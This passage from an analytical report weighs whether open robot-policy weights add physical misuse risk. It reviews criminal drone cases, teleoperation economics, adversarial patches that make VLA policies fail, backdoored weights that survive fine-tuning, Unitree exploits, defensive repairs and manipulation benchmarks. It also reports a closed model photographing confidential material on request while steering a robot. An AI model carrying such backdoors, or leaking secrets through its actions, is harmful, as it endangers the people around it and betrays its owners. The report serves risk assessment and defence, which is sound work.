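Police have seen pilots for hire. Tangermann's *Police Warn of Robot Crime Wave* quotes Europol on "drone pilots selling their services online", which Europol describes as a shift from "crime-as-a-service to crime-at-a-distance". This matters for the fourth premise because someone with no skill at the controls may be able to hire someone who has it. However, Europol gives examples and not a count, so the size of the market is unknown, and a pilot who can fly a drone can't necessarily work a robot arm.

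The Irish Examiner's *We must match drone and robot tech* reports that Europol dates reported criminal drone use to about 2010 and calls the period since then a 15-year learning process. Criminal groups can now build advanced drones in small workshops, and in 2022 police discovered the first known underwater drones in criminal use. Europol treats 2022 as a turning point, when organised crime began using unmanned systems in the air, on the ground and under water, according to Riehle (2026) in *Europol Report on the Impact of Robotics and Unmanned Systems*.

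The scenarios for 2035 go much further. They include robots used for theft, attackers hacking into care robots, and theft and vandalism by people who have lost their jobs to machines. Unmanned Airspace's *Europol sets out the future of drone use and threats* mentions another, in which swarms replace individual drones. These are planning exercises. Van der Hoeven's *Europol Warns* calls them plausible scenarios, not predictions of an imminent dystopia, and a Europol spokesperson told the *Telegraph* that the agency can't predict the future. Denis Niezgoda of Locus Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, expects technical and regulatory barriers to keep the more extreme scenarios from coming true by 2035. Locus has a commercial interest in easing fears about robots, but the point about technical barriers is fair.

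Only the observations count as evidence about the baseline. They concern hired pilots, smuggling craft and home-built drones, and none shows a criminal using a general-purpose action policy to handle objects.

### Crimes with robots on the ground

Ten months after Europol published its report, police in Cologne seized a humanoid robot as evidence. According to ABC News' *Police confiscate robot that groped 16-year-old girl* (2026), the robot, about 120 centimetres tall, had touched a girl sexually on a street at night. A police spokesman called the case "new territory for us". The suspects are the robot's presumed owner, aged 16, and a 19-year-old companion, who reportedly streamed the incident online. Neither had been charged when the story was published in October.

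Investigators were examining whether somebody had programmed the robot's movements in advance or controlled them live, which are the two baseline methods. The robot may well use a trained network to keep its balance, as many humanoids do, but such a network does not choose whom to approach. The alleged offence also required little strength and no access to a building, so the barriers that would stop a robot burglar did not apply.

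An older case involved an even simpler machine, a remote-controlled toy car with little more than a motor and wheels. CBS News' *American Teen Arrested For Using Remote-Controlled Toy Vehicle To Smuggle Meth* reports that US border officers arrested a 16-year-old in 2019 after finding the teenager hiding in thick brush with the car and a load of methamphetamine.

Few crimes with ground robots have been documented. Neither of these cases involves the kind of robot arm that would lift the mug or is known to involve a learned manipulation policy. There may be others, since nobody keeps a systematic record. Righetti and Boulanin recommend that a professional body start recording which technology people misused, where, and for what.

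The lack of cases is weak evidence either way. If teleoperation is good enough for every criminal purpose, criminals would have no reason to use open policies. But there would also be no cases if the policies had been too new and unreliable to use, and most of the main open releases date from 2025 or later.

### Completed tasks per hour of attention

Success rates alone make teleoperation look better than it is, because they ignore the operator's time. Consider an office where cups pile up on the tables every afternoon and a robot carries them to the kitchen one by one. An operator-hour is one hour of one person's full attention. The number of cups delivered for each operator-hour is

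completed tasks per operator-hour = 60 × success rate ÷ minutes of attention per attempt.

The inputs in this table are illustrative:

| Method | Success rate | Attention per attempt | Cups per operator-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | 80% | 20 minutes | 2.4 |
| Policy, mostly unattended | 46% | 5 minutes | 5.5 |
| Policy, watched throughout | 46% | 20 minutes | 1.4 |

The policy fails more often than it succeeds, but if it needs only five minutes of help per attempt, a person can complete more than twice as many tasks with it as by driving the robot by hand. If someone has to supervise it the whole time, it is less productive than manual control. The two methods break even when the policy needs 20 × 0.46 ÷ 0.80 = 11.5 minutes of attention per attempt. How often a robot gets stuck and how long it takes to get it working again can matter as much as the success rate that developers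 advertise.

The gain depends on having more than one robot. Suppose each attempt takes the robot 20 minutes, so one robot makes three attempts an hour. Under the policy, it delivers about 1.4 cups an hour, whether or not anyone is watching. A teleoperator with the same robot delivers 2.4. To reach 5.5, the person needs four robots working at once, each needing five minutes of help per attempt. With one robot, the policy frees its owner's time but gets less done than teleoperation.

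Set-up also takes time. If getting the policy to work takes ten hours longer than connecting a remote control, a teleoperator delivers N cups in N ÷ 2.4 hours of attention, and the policy's owner delivers them in 10 + N ÷ 5.52. The policy takes less attention overall from the 43rd cup onward. An office would reach that number within two weeks, but someone who plans to do one thing once would not recover the ten hours spent on set-up.

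A script could beat both methods if the cups always stood in the same place. With a 95% success rate and one minute of operator attention per attempt, it would deliver 57 cups per operator-hour, given enough robots. So the policy has an advantage only when a task is repeated many times and the details vary each time.

The formula also ignores the consequences of failure. At 12 attempts an hour, the four robots drop or abandon six or seven cups, while the teleoperator loses fewer than one. An office can clean up the spills and carry on, but a failed assault alerts the victim. The formula therefore overstates how useful policies are for violence against a particular person. It is more accurate for smuggling, where a failed trip may lose one machine and its load, but other trips can go ahead.

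### An operator can refuse or be caught

An operator, like any accomplice, can refuse or go to the police. Ginn and Goodwin describe human expertise as a vital point of intervention, because police can look for the pilots and engineers a drone operation depends on. If this objection holds, teleoperation is a poor substitute for a policy even when it performs the motion better, because the human operator is a safeguard that the policy lacks.

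The objection assumes that the attacker needs someone else to operate the robot. For a single act, the attacker can usually operate it alone, so there is no second person who might refuse. Most terrorists in Europe are in this position, given how many act alone. An attacker who needs a pilot may be able to hire one, as Europol's observation suggests, though every attempt to recruit one risks exposure.

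A policy also doesn't protect its user from being caught. Somebody still has to buy the robot, record demonstrations or test it, and bring it to the site. According to Unmanned Airspace, Europol complains that EU drone rules were written mainly for remotely piloted machines and don't set clear requirements for human oversight of autonomous ones. This is a gap in safety regulation, but the EU leaves it to national criminal law to punish drone crime, and a person who deliberately sends a robot to injure somebody should be liable whether a person or a policy controls its movements.

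The reply gets weaker as the number of robots grows. Suppose an attacker wants eleven robots teleoperated at once and must recruit ten other operators. If each independently has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Replacing the recruits with a policy would remove the risk that one of them talks, which does more to prevent large plots than small ones.

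### Where the substitutes run out

For a single act of misuse, someone willing and able to operate the robot can use teleoperation instead of a downloaded policy. The operator can improvise, needs no fine-tuning, and can use a cheap robot that can't run downloaded software. A better policy could eventually change this, but for now teleoperation is better in nearly every way except that the operator has to stay at the controls.

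If the link fails, the operator can no longer control the robot. In the invented example, teleoperation had an execution figure of 0.7. With the other figures unchanged, it would have to fall below 0.067 before the clumsy policy, with its 0.006 chance of overall success, was the better choice. An unreliable connection might not lower it that far, but a completely blocked one would. Ukrainian forces have plenty of skilled pilots and still fit some drones with machine vision, partly to cope with jamming, which is good evidence that autonomy can be worth having even when operators are available.

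Whether criminals would follow is less clear. The pilots Ginn and Goodwin consulted saw three drawbacks for criminals in AI-guided drones: high cost, unreliability and the difficulty of getting the software. They thought all three were shrinking. Publishing a robot policy's weights immediately removes the third but leaves the cost of the robot and much of the unreliability. Like a policy, a script works without a link to an operator, so the added risk lies in acts where the robot must respond to what it finds.

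Another exception is someone who can't operate a robot and can't hire or persuade anyone who can. This group is probably small for walking robots, which almost anyone can steer, and larger for tasks that require precise control of a robot arm. An open policy helps such a person only if setting it up is easier than learning to operate the robot. It usually isn't yet, although a coding assistant helps with both.

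Teleoperation and scripted control are least adequate when one person wants to run many robots on a task that differs each time. Scripts can't handle the variation, and teleoperation needs nearly as many people as robots. If robots running a policy each need five minutes of attention per 20-minute attempt, one person can keep four of them busy. If they need only one minute, the same person could run twenty, and the limit would then be the price of the robots.

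## Harm through robots that other people own

If a hospital already runs twenty robots, an offender who can make them misbehave doesn't need to obtain any or get them into the building, so the price of twenty robots is no obstacle. The hardware and access premises then do little to reduce the risk, and the limit they put on added risk in the invented example (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15) no longer applies.

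An offender could interfere with what the robot's cameras record, get the owner to download tampered weights, or take control through an ordinary security flaw. Open weights matter for the first two methods but hardly at all for the third.

### Patterns that make a policy fail

Because a policy relies on camera images, a printed pattern in the robot's view can disrupt it, and researchers can compute patterns that are far more disruptive than random ones. The techniques described here require a policy's weights, but not necessarily those of the policy on the robot, since a pattern developed on a published policy may also work on others. The more often it does, the more a release endangers robots that run other policies.

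*When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) developed a pattern on OpenVLA. In simulation, the pattern cut the success rate of a close derivative, OpenVLA-OFT, from 98% to 6%. For versions of OpenVLA-OFT that each specialised in one group of tasks, the rate fell less, from 97% to 44% on average. For π0, which has a different design and training data, it fell only from 92% to 86%. These results suggested that companies building on a published model inherit its weaknesses, while those that train their own are fairly safe.

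Two studies from November 2026 cast doubt on the second half of that. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RefCloth*, put the pattern on a tablecloth, and Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, used a smaller square. Both found large effects on policies unrelated to the one they had started from:

| Pattern developed on | Policy tested | Normal success | Success with pattern | Study |
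|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT (derivative) | 98% | 6% | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA | π0 | 92% | 86% | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | 90% | 13% | *RefCloth* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | 94% | 49% | *RefCloth* |
| FastWAM (world action model) | π0 | 93% | 24% | *One Patch, Many Policies* |
| FastWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | 96% | 49% | *One Patch, Many Policies* |
| FastWAM | Cosmos Policy (world action model) | 99% | 39% | *One Patch, Many Policies* |

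Part of each drop in success rate would have happened without access to any model's weights. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, a random pattern lowered π0's success rate from 93% to 76%. In *RefCloth*, a plain cloth lowered it from 90% to 76%, and cloths with random patterns lowered it to 56%. π0.5 still succeeded 86% of the time with random cloths, so most of its drop to 49% comes from the computed pattern.

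Better techniques explain only part of the difference between 86% and 24% for π0. *One Patch, Many Policies* adapted the older technique to FastWAM and tested it under its own conditions, where π0 succeeded 49% of the time. The starting model and test conditions therefore seem to matter a great deal, which makes it hard to predict which robots are at risk based on how their models are related.

These simulations probably overstate how well patterns carry over to a company's private policy. Every policy in them was trained on LIBERO, with the same simulated arm and much the same scenes. A policy trained on a company's own robots and recordings might share fewer weaknesses with the published ones. There is little evidence from real robots. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each with a printed pattern, and the robot failed every time. *One Patch, Many Policies* also reports that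 printed patterns disrupted a real robot.

All three studies measured failure at a task, which falls far short of control over what the robot does instead. In one *RefCloth* run, the robot put milk in the basket instead of ketchup. *One Patch, Many Policies* showed that an attacker could choose which of two objects the robot mishandled, and in nearly nine out of ten failed runs the robot still handled the other correctly. Someone with that much control might make a robot fumble the mug of boiling water, but couldn't count on the water spilling on a particular person.

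The attacker also still needs some access, because somebody has to get the pattern into the room. A person who can do that could also cover a camera or unplug the robot. A computed pattern is worse than either of these because the robot keeps moving when it should have stopped, and because one design can work in many places.

Open weights therefore add a real means of sabotaging a robot that runs a published policy or a close derivative. One more release probably adds little risk for other robots, because an offender can already develop patterns on several published policies that nobody can withdraw.

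### Weights that someone has tampered with

An owner who downloads a policy has to trust whoever uploaded it. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) altered the weights of three open policies to add a hidden fault, known as a backdoor. Each policy worked normally until a particular object, such as a blue mug, came into view.

Owners usually fine-tune a downloaded policy on their own demonstrations. This mostly erased the fault when an earlier technique was used, but Zhou and colleagues found that theirs survived. After fine-tuning on clean data, the tampered OpenVLA succeeded at 95% of simulated tasks without the object in view and 3% with it. For π0.5, the figures were 91% and 8%. An owner who tested either policy without the object would have seen little wrong.

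On a real Franka arm, they report an attack success rate of 79.8%, which sounds as if the arm misbehaved four times out of five. The measure is a ratio:

attack success = (1 − success with object ÷ normal success) × (success without object ÷ normal success)

Normal success is the success rate of an untampered policy under the same conditions. In one task, the arm had to put an item in a box. The untampered policy succeeded in 18% of attempts, as did the tampered policy when the object that triggers the fault was absent. With that object present, the tampered policy succeeded in 2%. The attack success is therefore (1 − 2/18) × 18/18 = 89%, although the object changed the result in only about 16 of every 100 attempts. Across the three real tasks, success fell from 28% to 5%. The fault clearly still worked on the physical arm, but few people would have used an arm that failed so often even when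 the fault wasn't triggered.

The measure also counts any failure as a success for the attacker, whether the arm knocked something over or just missed. Zhou and colleagues tried three simple defences, two that degraded the camera images and one that reset part of the weights. The attack success rate stayed above 87% with each of them.

Open release matters more here than in interference, because the offender needs a copy of the policy to alter and a way to offer the altered version to strangers. If a manufacturer installs a closed policy, an offender would have to compromise the company or its update system. However, owners can protect themselves easily by downloading only from the original developer and comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer publishes. This catches a swapped file, but not a fault that was already present when the developer computed the fingerprint.

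Adapted versions that strangers share are riskier. An owner with an unusual robot can save days of engineering by using a version that already works on it, and may know nothing about the person who made it. Someone who tampers with a version can't choose who downloads it, so tampering suits a person who wants to cause trouble widely better than one with a grudge against a neighbour.

### Taking over the robot itself

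In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE 2025 35027* (2025) lists the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids, which share firmware, and confirms that an attacker could run commands with full privileges. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the attack works over Bluetooth. According to the researchers, a compromised robot could automatically take over others within range. To the magazine's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

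In *Cybersecurity AI*, a wider assessment of the G1, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) found that the robot sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. They still considered its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that security in other commercial robots is weak.

Makris and Finisterre had already found a way into an older robot dog, the Go1, and tested it on each other's machines. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found the web service behind this backdoor could watch live video from online robots and fully control any that still had the default password. In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) described two more flaws. Unitree had closed a route into other owners'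 robots in July, but nobody could confirm which firmware version, if any, fixed the rest. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another Go2 flaw, from October, with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and no known exploitation.

Other makers' robots have similar flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) covers flaws in robot vacuums and a military-style robot dog, but describes the practical risk to most British households as small today.

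None of these flaws involves open policy weights. An intruder who gains full control can steer the robot by hand, which is usually the better method for a single act. If the robot already runs a policy that follows instructions, the intruder may only have to type a command, because the owner has done all the integration. This works equally well whether the policy's weights are open or closed.

Open weights could help an intruder who controls fifty robots but can steer only one at a time. If the robots have no suitable policy of their own, a published one might give them the skill they lack. But each robot would need a way to run the policy, and many of the robots now exposed to intruders lack the hands needed to carry it out.

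### Using the weights to make repairs

Defenders can use the same access to find weaknesses and fix them. In *VLAGuard*, Yin and Zhang (2026) developed a disruptive pattern for OpenVLA and then retrained the part of the policy that processes images, which they couldn't have done without the weights. In simulation, the failure rate under attack dropped from 100% to 25.9%. Across 2,000 trials on real robots, average success under attack rose from 23.0% to 67.4%, and the repaired policy ran as fast as before. It still fails about one time in three under attack, so it isn't secure, but it is much harder to sabotage.

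Outsiders can also learn why policies are fragile. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes an experiment that recorded activity inside π0.5 during one task and inserted it while the policy was attempting another. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot followed the path of the recorded task despite the different scene in front of it. When the same technique was used on a real arm after a block had been moved 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the block's old position in all 50 attempts, and closed on empty air if nothing was there. The recorded activity apparently encoded a place rather than an object. That finding could help developers design better training, but it could also help attackers look for weak spots.

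Keeping a policy's weights private doesn't remove its weaknesses. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites an experiment in which Claude, a closed model, was steering a robot and photographed confidential material when a user asked, although it would refuse to reveal such secrets in text. A company can test its own closed policy, and may do it well, but it gives up outsiders' help in finding weaknesses.

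That help may be scarce. The institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies building general-purpose robot models and humanoids, and estimates that dedicated funding for the safety of those models "rounds to zero". The institute has an interest in a low estimate because it is seeking donations for this work, but the field is clearly small.

Owners also have to install a repaired version themselves, and those who fine-tuned the old one may have to fine-tune again. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) investigates whether defences learned on some tasks can protect a separately specialised policy without repeating the training against attacks. If repairs carry over as readily as disruptive patterns seem to, each repair would be far more useful to defenders.

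An experiment could test whether releasing a robot policy's weights helps attackers or defenders more. Researchers would take a robot whose policy nobody outside the company has seen. They would give some attack teams its weights and others only the policies already public. The difference in how often the robot fails would show how much a release helps attackers. Outside repair teams would then get the weights, and new attack teams would try to disrupt the repaired policy.

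Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot under attack completes its task 40% of the time when attackers have only other people's policies, 10% when they have its own weights, and 60% when they have its weights but its owner has installed a repair made by outsiders. If a share *r* of owners install the repair, the average success rate after release is 60*r* + 10(1 − *r*) percent. This exceeds 40% only if *r* is above 0.6, so release protects robots on balance above that share and harms them below it. If the company repaired its closed policy without outside help, the 40% would rise, and so would the share of owners who must install the outsiders' repair for release to help.

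It is therefore worth measuring how quickly robot owners install fixes, which can be done without attack teams. Manufacturers could count how many of their robots still run old firmware a month after a fix is released, and model developers could do the same for old weights. For the G1 flaws of August 2026, owners didn't even have a version confirmed to fix them.

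## Autonomous manipulation in unfamiliar places

In the invented example, a downloaded policy, once set up, succeeds at the motion with probability 0.4. Nobody has measured this probability for an attack, but researchers do measure how often robots complete harmless tasks, such as putting a cup on a plate. The best-scoring policy known to have open weights now completes just under half of the tasks in one large simulated set without practice. The argument that marginal risk is low depends on how fast that share rises and whether it stays as high in a building the robot has never entered.

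### What the tests measured

RoboLab-120 is a set of 120 simulated tasks from NVIDIA. *RoboLab* (2026) introduced them partly to find out how much simulation can reveal about a policy's behaviour on a real robot. Some tasks depend on an object's colour or size, some on counting or position, and others on a procedure such as stacking.

A policy normally gets ten attempts at each task, or 1,200 in all. On NVIDIA's leaderboard in early December 2026, Praxis-1 has a success rate of 46.2%, π0.5 has 28.0%, and π0, which Physical Intelligence published in early 2025, has 5.0%. Anyone can download all three, so the best open score on this test has risen about ninefold from π0 to Praxis-1. Praxis-1's success rate also falls less on harder tasks, from 47% on simple tasks to 40% on complex ones, while π0.5's falls from 30% to 14%.

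*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares policies on real robots. An evaluator chooses a place and a task, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, and records which did better. Evaluators at seven universities made 612 such comparisons for the original study, all with the same type of arm. The comparisons only rank the policies, so the top one could still fail most tasks.

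The ranking has since become harder to interpret. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, the world action model DreamZero is near the top, and Spirit, an open VLA from a Chinese start-up, is competing for first place based on few trials. Teams that volunteered to test policies often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and the organisers now flag policies that have little data. NVIDIA reports that policies rank much the same in RoboLab-120 as in RoboArena, which supports the order of the simulated scores but not their size.

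*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Apple of two open policies on a real arm at a table. Each policy made nine attempts at each of twelve tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 30 of 108 attempts (28%), and FLUX 3 Action, a world action model, in 49 (45%). Their scores in simulation were very close, at 28.0% and 42.9%. The real and simulated tasks were different, so the match is partly luck, but the simulation doesn't seem to overstate these policies' success rates much.

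The main result concerns a different kind of controller, a program called AMP1 that connects robots to general AI models of the kind people use for writing and programming. The model receives camera images, writes a short piece of code that moves the arm, and then uses new images to choose the next step. It gets no demonstrations and no training on the tasks. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, AMP1 succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on RoboLab-120. With Claude Opus 5.5, it succeeded in 104 of the 108 attempts on real robots. In one task, the arm had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl was too wide to grip, so AMP1 slid the plate up to the bowl and pushed the bowl onto it.

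As late as mid-2026, the Physical AI Safety Institute wrote in a paper that developers didn't let language models control robots directly because the results were poor. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* covered CaP-Agent0, an earlier system that also relied on a general model. On one set of simulated tasks, CaP-Agent0 succeeded 18.2% of the time without practice, compared with 95.2% for AMP1.

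AMP1 is slow. A successful attempt on the real robot took 280 seconds on average, and the robot spent 211 of them waiting for the model's output. The model also can't change a movement once it has started, so nearly all the tests used stationary objects. The comparison with the two open policies slightly favored AMP1. The arm stops when it hits something with too much force, and AMP1 could clear the stop and carry on, while a stop ended the attempt for the other two. Under that stricter rule, AMP1 succeeded 94 times, still nearly twice as often as FLUX 3 Action.

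Humanoids are harder to control than a single arm. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It succeeded in every episode with a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, but in only 31 of 70 on the other seven tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

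Physical Intelligence has tested a newer policy on tasks that it never practised. In the company's *π0.7* (April 2026), a robot told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer made a few false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. After several such sessions, the company trained a second component to supply the instructions, and the robot could then work without the coach. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* found that the training data included a video of an arm opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, so the task was less new than it looked. For misuse, it hardly matters how new a skill is, as long as the robot can do what its user wants.

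Physical Intelligence also had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which it had no laundry recordings. The Decoder reports an 80% success rate, which matched that of people with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation experience on their first attempts with those arms. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the model can follow varied instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. The announcement doesn't mention releasing the weights.

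Google DeepMind's newest policy is also closed. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced it on 10 November as the company's most capable VLA, and only robotics partners can use it. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, and succeeded 96% of the time. Google hasn't said how many attempts it counted or how long the robot worked. A production line is also a very familiar place for a robot, because the bins and brackets are the same every day.

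| Controller | Weights | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | Open | Simulation (RoboLab-120) | 46.2% |
| π0.5 | Open | Simulation (RoboLab-120) | 28.0% |
| AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | Simulation (RoboLab-120) | 85.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Simulation, new rooms after practice | 61% |
| π0.5 | Open | Real arm at a laboratory table | 28% |
| FLUX 3 Action | Open | Real arm at a laboratory table | 45% |
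| AMP1 with Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Real arm at a laboratory table | 96% |
| π0.7 | No release announced | Real arms new to the task | 80% (T-shirts) |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closed, partners only | Prepared production lines | 96% |

None of these success rates comes from a real building that was new to the robot, where most attacks would happen. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a February review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots could tidy up and fold laundry in homes they had never entered. Developers had hardly tested other household tasks in unfamiliar homes, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill transfers until someone has shown that it does.

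### How step errors add up

Success falls quickly when an act needs several tasks in a row, as the earlier GR00T 2 figures show. If the tasks are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing all n is pⁿ.

| Success per step | All of 10 steps | All of 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Raising a robot's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% cuts its failure rate on ten-step jobs from about two in three to one in ten, even though the improvement looks modest in a developer's announcement.

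Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, measured the effect in simulation. Their policy succeeded at 80% of single tasks, but at only 19% of jobs that combined 2 to 15 such tasks and required the robot to move between work surfaces. Compounding failures were only part of the explanation, although an 80% success rate per task would by itself fall to about 19% after seven or eight tasks. Of the 81 failures they examined, 53% came from handling objects, 26% from the robot moving to the wrong place or stopping in a bad position, and 21% from the planning software choosing the wrong target or losing track of the job.

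Wang and colleagues then improved the system without changing the policy's weights. They gave the planner worked examples and a memory of earlier camera views, and added checks on where the robot and its gripper were. Success rose from 19% to 47% in simulation, and from 5 to 13 out of 20 on a real robot. Software that other people write can therefore make a policy much more useful after its release, and a developer who tests only the bare policy beforehand will miss this gain.

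The formula pⁿ also assumes that a single failed step ends the job. A person who drops a spoon picks it up again, and robots increasingly do the same. Let c be the chance that the robot notices a failure and can still try again. With one retry allowed, the success rate per step becomes

p′ = p + (1 − p) × c × p.

If p is 0.9 and c is 0.8, p′ is 0.972, and the robot completes ten steps 75% of the time instead of 35%. If c is 1, meaning the robot always gets a second try, p′ is 0.99. Second tries therefore let developers reach the reliability in the bottom rows of the table without making any individual movement more precise.

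Some of this is already happening. AMP1 went from 94 to 104 successes because it could clear a stop and try again. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that watches a robot's video to check whether a step has succeeded and suggests corrections. The model identifies key moments, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy.

Retrying doesn't help if the robot lacks the skill, as with the dishwasher, or if the failure can't be undone. In AMP1's four remaining failures on the real arm, cubes fell outside a plate or a bowl rolled off the table. An attack would usually include some steps that can be retried and some that can't. A robot alone in a corridor can try a door handle again, but it can't retry pouring boiling water on someone who has jumped out of the way. If nine steps each succeed 99% of the time with retries, and a tenth that can't be retried succeeds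 90% of the time, the whole act succeeds about 82% of the time.

Time is another limit. Ten tasks at AMP1's average of 280 seconds would take 47 minutes, which is most of a small humanoid's battery life. A robot that stands still for minutes at a time also attracts attention.

### Five gains that would change the verdict

Each of the five gains below would weaken at least one premise of the argument that open weights add little physical misuse risk. The numbers in the last column are judgements about what would count as convincing, not established thresholds.

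| Gain | Premise it weakens | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot work in unseen places | Engineering effort | Outside testers take an open policy into 20 unfamiliar buildings, and it completes 90% of ordinary tasks on the first attempt |
| Long tasks without supervision | Existing substitutes | A robot works a full day on varied tasks, and its developer publishes the uncut video and a count of human interventions |
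| Transfer to a new body without expert help | Engineering effort, and partly hardware | Novices get a published policy working within a day on a robot its developer never used |
| One person running many robots | Existing substitutes | A company reports one supervisor for 20 robots that handle varied objects |
| Skilled manual work that now needs training | Existing substitutes | Untrained people use a robot to complete a harmless laboratory procedure that they fail by hand and by teleoperation |

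Open policies are roughly halfway to doing simple tabletop tasks zero-shot. Praxis-1's 46% is in the same range as the 40% that NVIDIA reported for GR00T 2 on unpractised tasks, though the tests differ. Bagherieh and colleagues report that vague instructions cut π0.5's score on RoboLab-120 from 28.0% to 15.2%, and FLUX 3 Action's from 42.9% to 28.4%. An attacker can choose words carefully, so this sensitivity to wording reduces the risk less than the average scores suggest. Unfamiliar rooms probably reduce it more, but nobody can say how much until someone publishes success rates from real buildings. RoboArena's evaluators already record how far each policy gets with a task, so they could collect much of this evidence with little extra work.

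Transfer to a new body seems closer. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that a closed policy small enough to run on the robot could adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. AMP1 runs unchanged on single arms, pairs of arms and mobile robots, and needs only a description of the robot and its cameras. When Bagherieh and colleagues withheld depth measurements and camera settings, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out the settings by moving the wrist camera. It still succeeded in 75.8% of simulated attempts, compared with 10.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Skilled researchers had built the connection to the robot in every case, but general models are getting good at that too, as Ilie and colleagues found with the robot dog.

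Developers have shown less evidence of long, unsupervised work. Rivière and Denain describe an uncut hour in which a humanoid sorted packages at roughly a quarter of a worker's speed, with a claimed accuracy above 95%, but this was one task in one place. AMP1 succeeds 79% of the time on the hardest RoboLab-120 tasks, but those are tabletop tasks that don't require a robot to travel through a building and return.

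One person running many robots is common in warehouses, where the machines mostly carry things along known routes. The closest case Rivière and Denain describe for handling varied objects is Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stores goods and calls a person when it can't manage an item. The earlier calculation with cups showed that the key number is how much help each robot needs. Companies know how often their robots call for help, but few publish it. Google DeepMind also has robots working as a team, which could reduce the number of calls, but a person would still have to help if every robot failed at the same door.

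Forecasts of when robots will be able to do this may be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The roboticist Benjie Holson, who believed home robots were 15 years away, published a series of household challenges for humanoids, and Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat the test within months. But Rivière and Denain put the average reliability of Physical Intelligence's robots on those challenges at about 52%, and the company usually recorded several hours of training data for each challenge. A robot can succeed on video years before it works reliably in an unfamiliar kitchen.

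### Laboratory work, advice and hands

Unlike the other gains, a policy's ability to do skilled manual work can't be matched by teleoperation. Someone who can't carry out a delicate procedure by hand won't manage it through a remote-controlled gripper either. A policy with the skill would give that person a new ability, rather than just saving them effort as a policy that pours water does.

Laboratory biology is the example that worries people most, because a few mistakes there could have far worse consequences than anything one robot could do with a household object. Much of the work depends on skills that people learn through repeated practice, usually alongside someone who already has them, such as measuring small volumes, keeping samples clean and recognising when something looks wrong.

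*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested the effect of advice alone in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

This result is evidence about AI advice, so it doesn't show that AI in general adds little to biological risk, as people sometimes conclude. Someone who gets advice still has to do the physical work. A robot with a good policy does that work itself, and its owner needs much less skill. If the novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, a capable robot could remove that barrier. If they failed because they couldn't judge whether a step had worked, a robot's steadiness would help much less. The reported result doesn't show which it was. The lack of a significant difference also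 doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and the models have improved a great deal since.

The two aids can also be used together. In the air fryer test, a person's spoken advice made π0.7 far more successful, and a language model could give similar advice. AMP1 combines them in one general model, which works out the procedure and moves the arm. A trial of robot assistance would therefore need separate groups for advice alone, a robot alone, and both.

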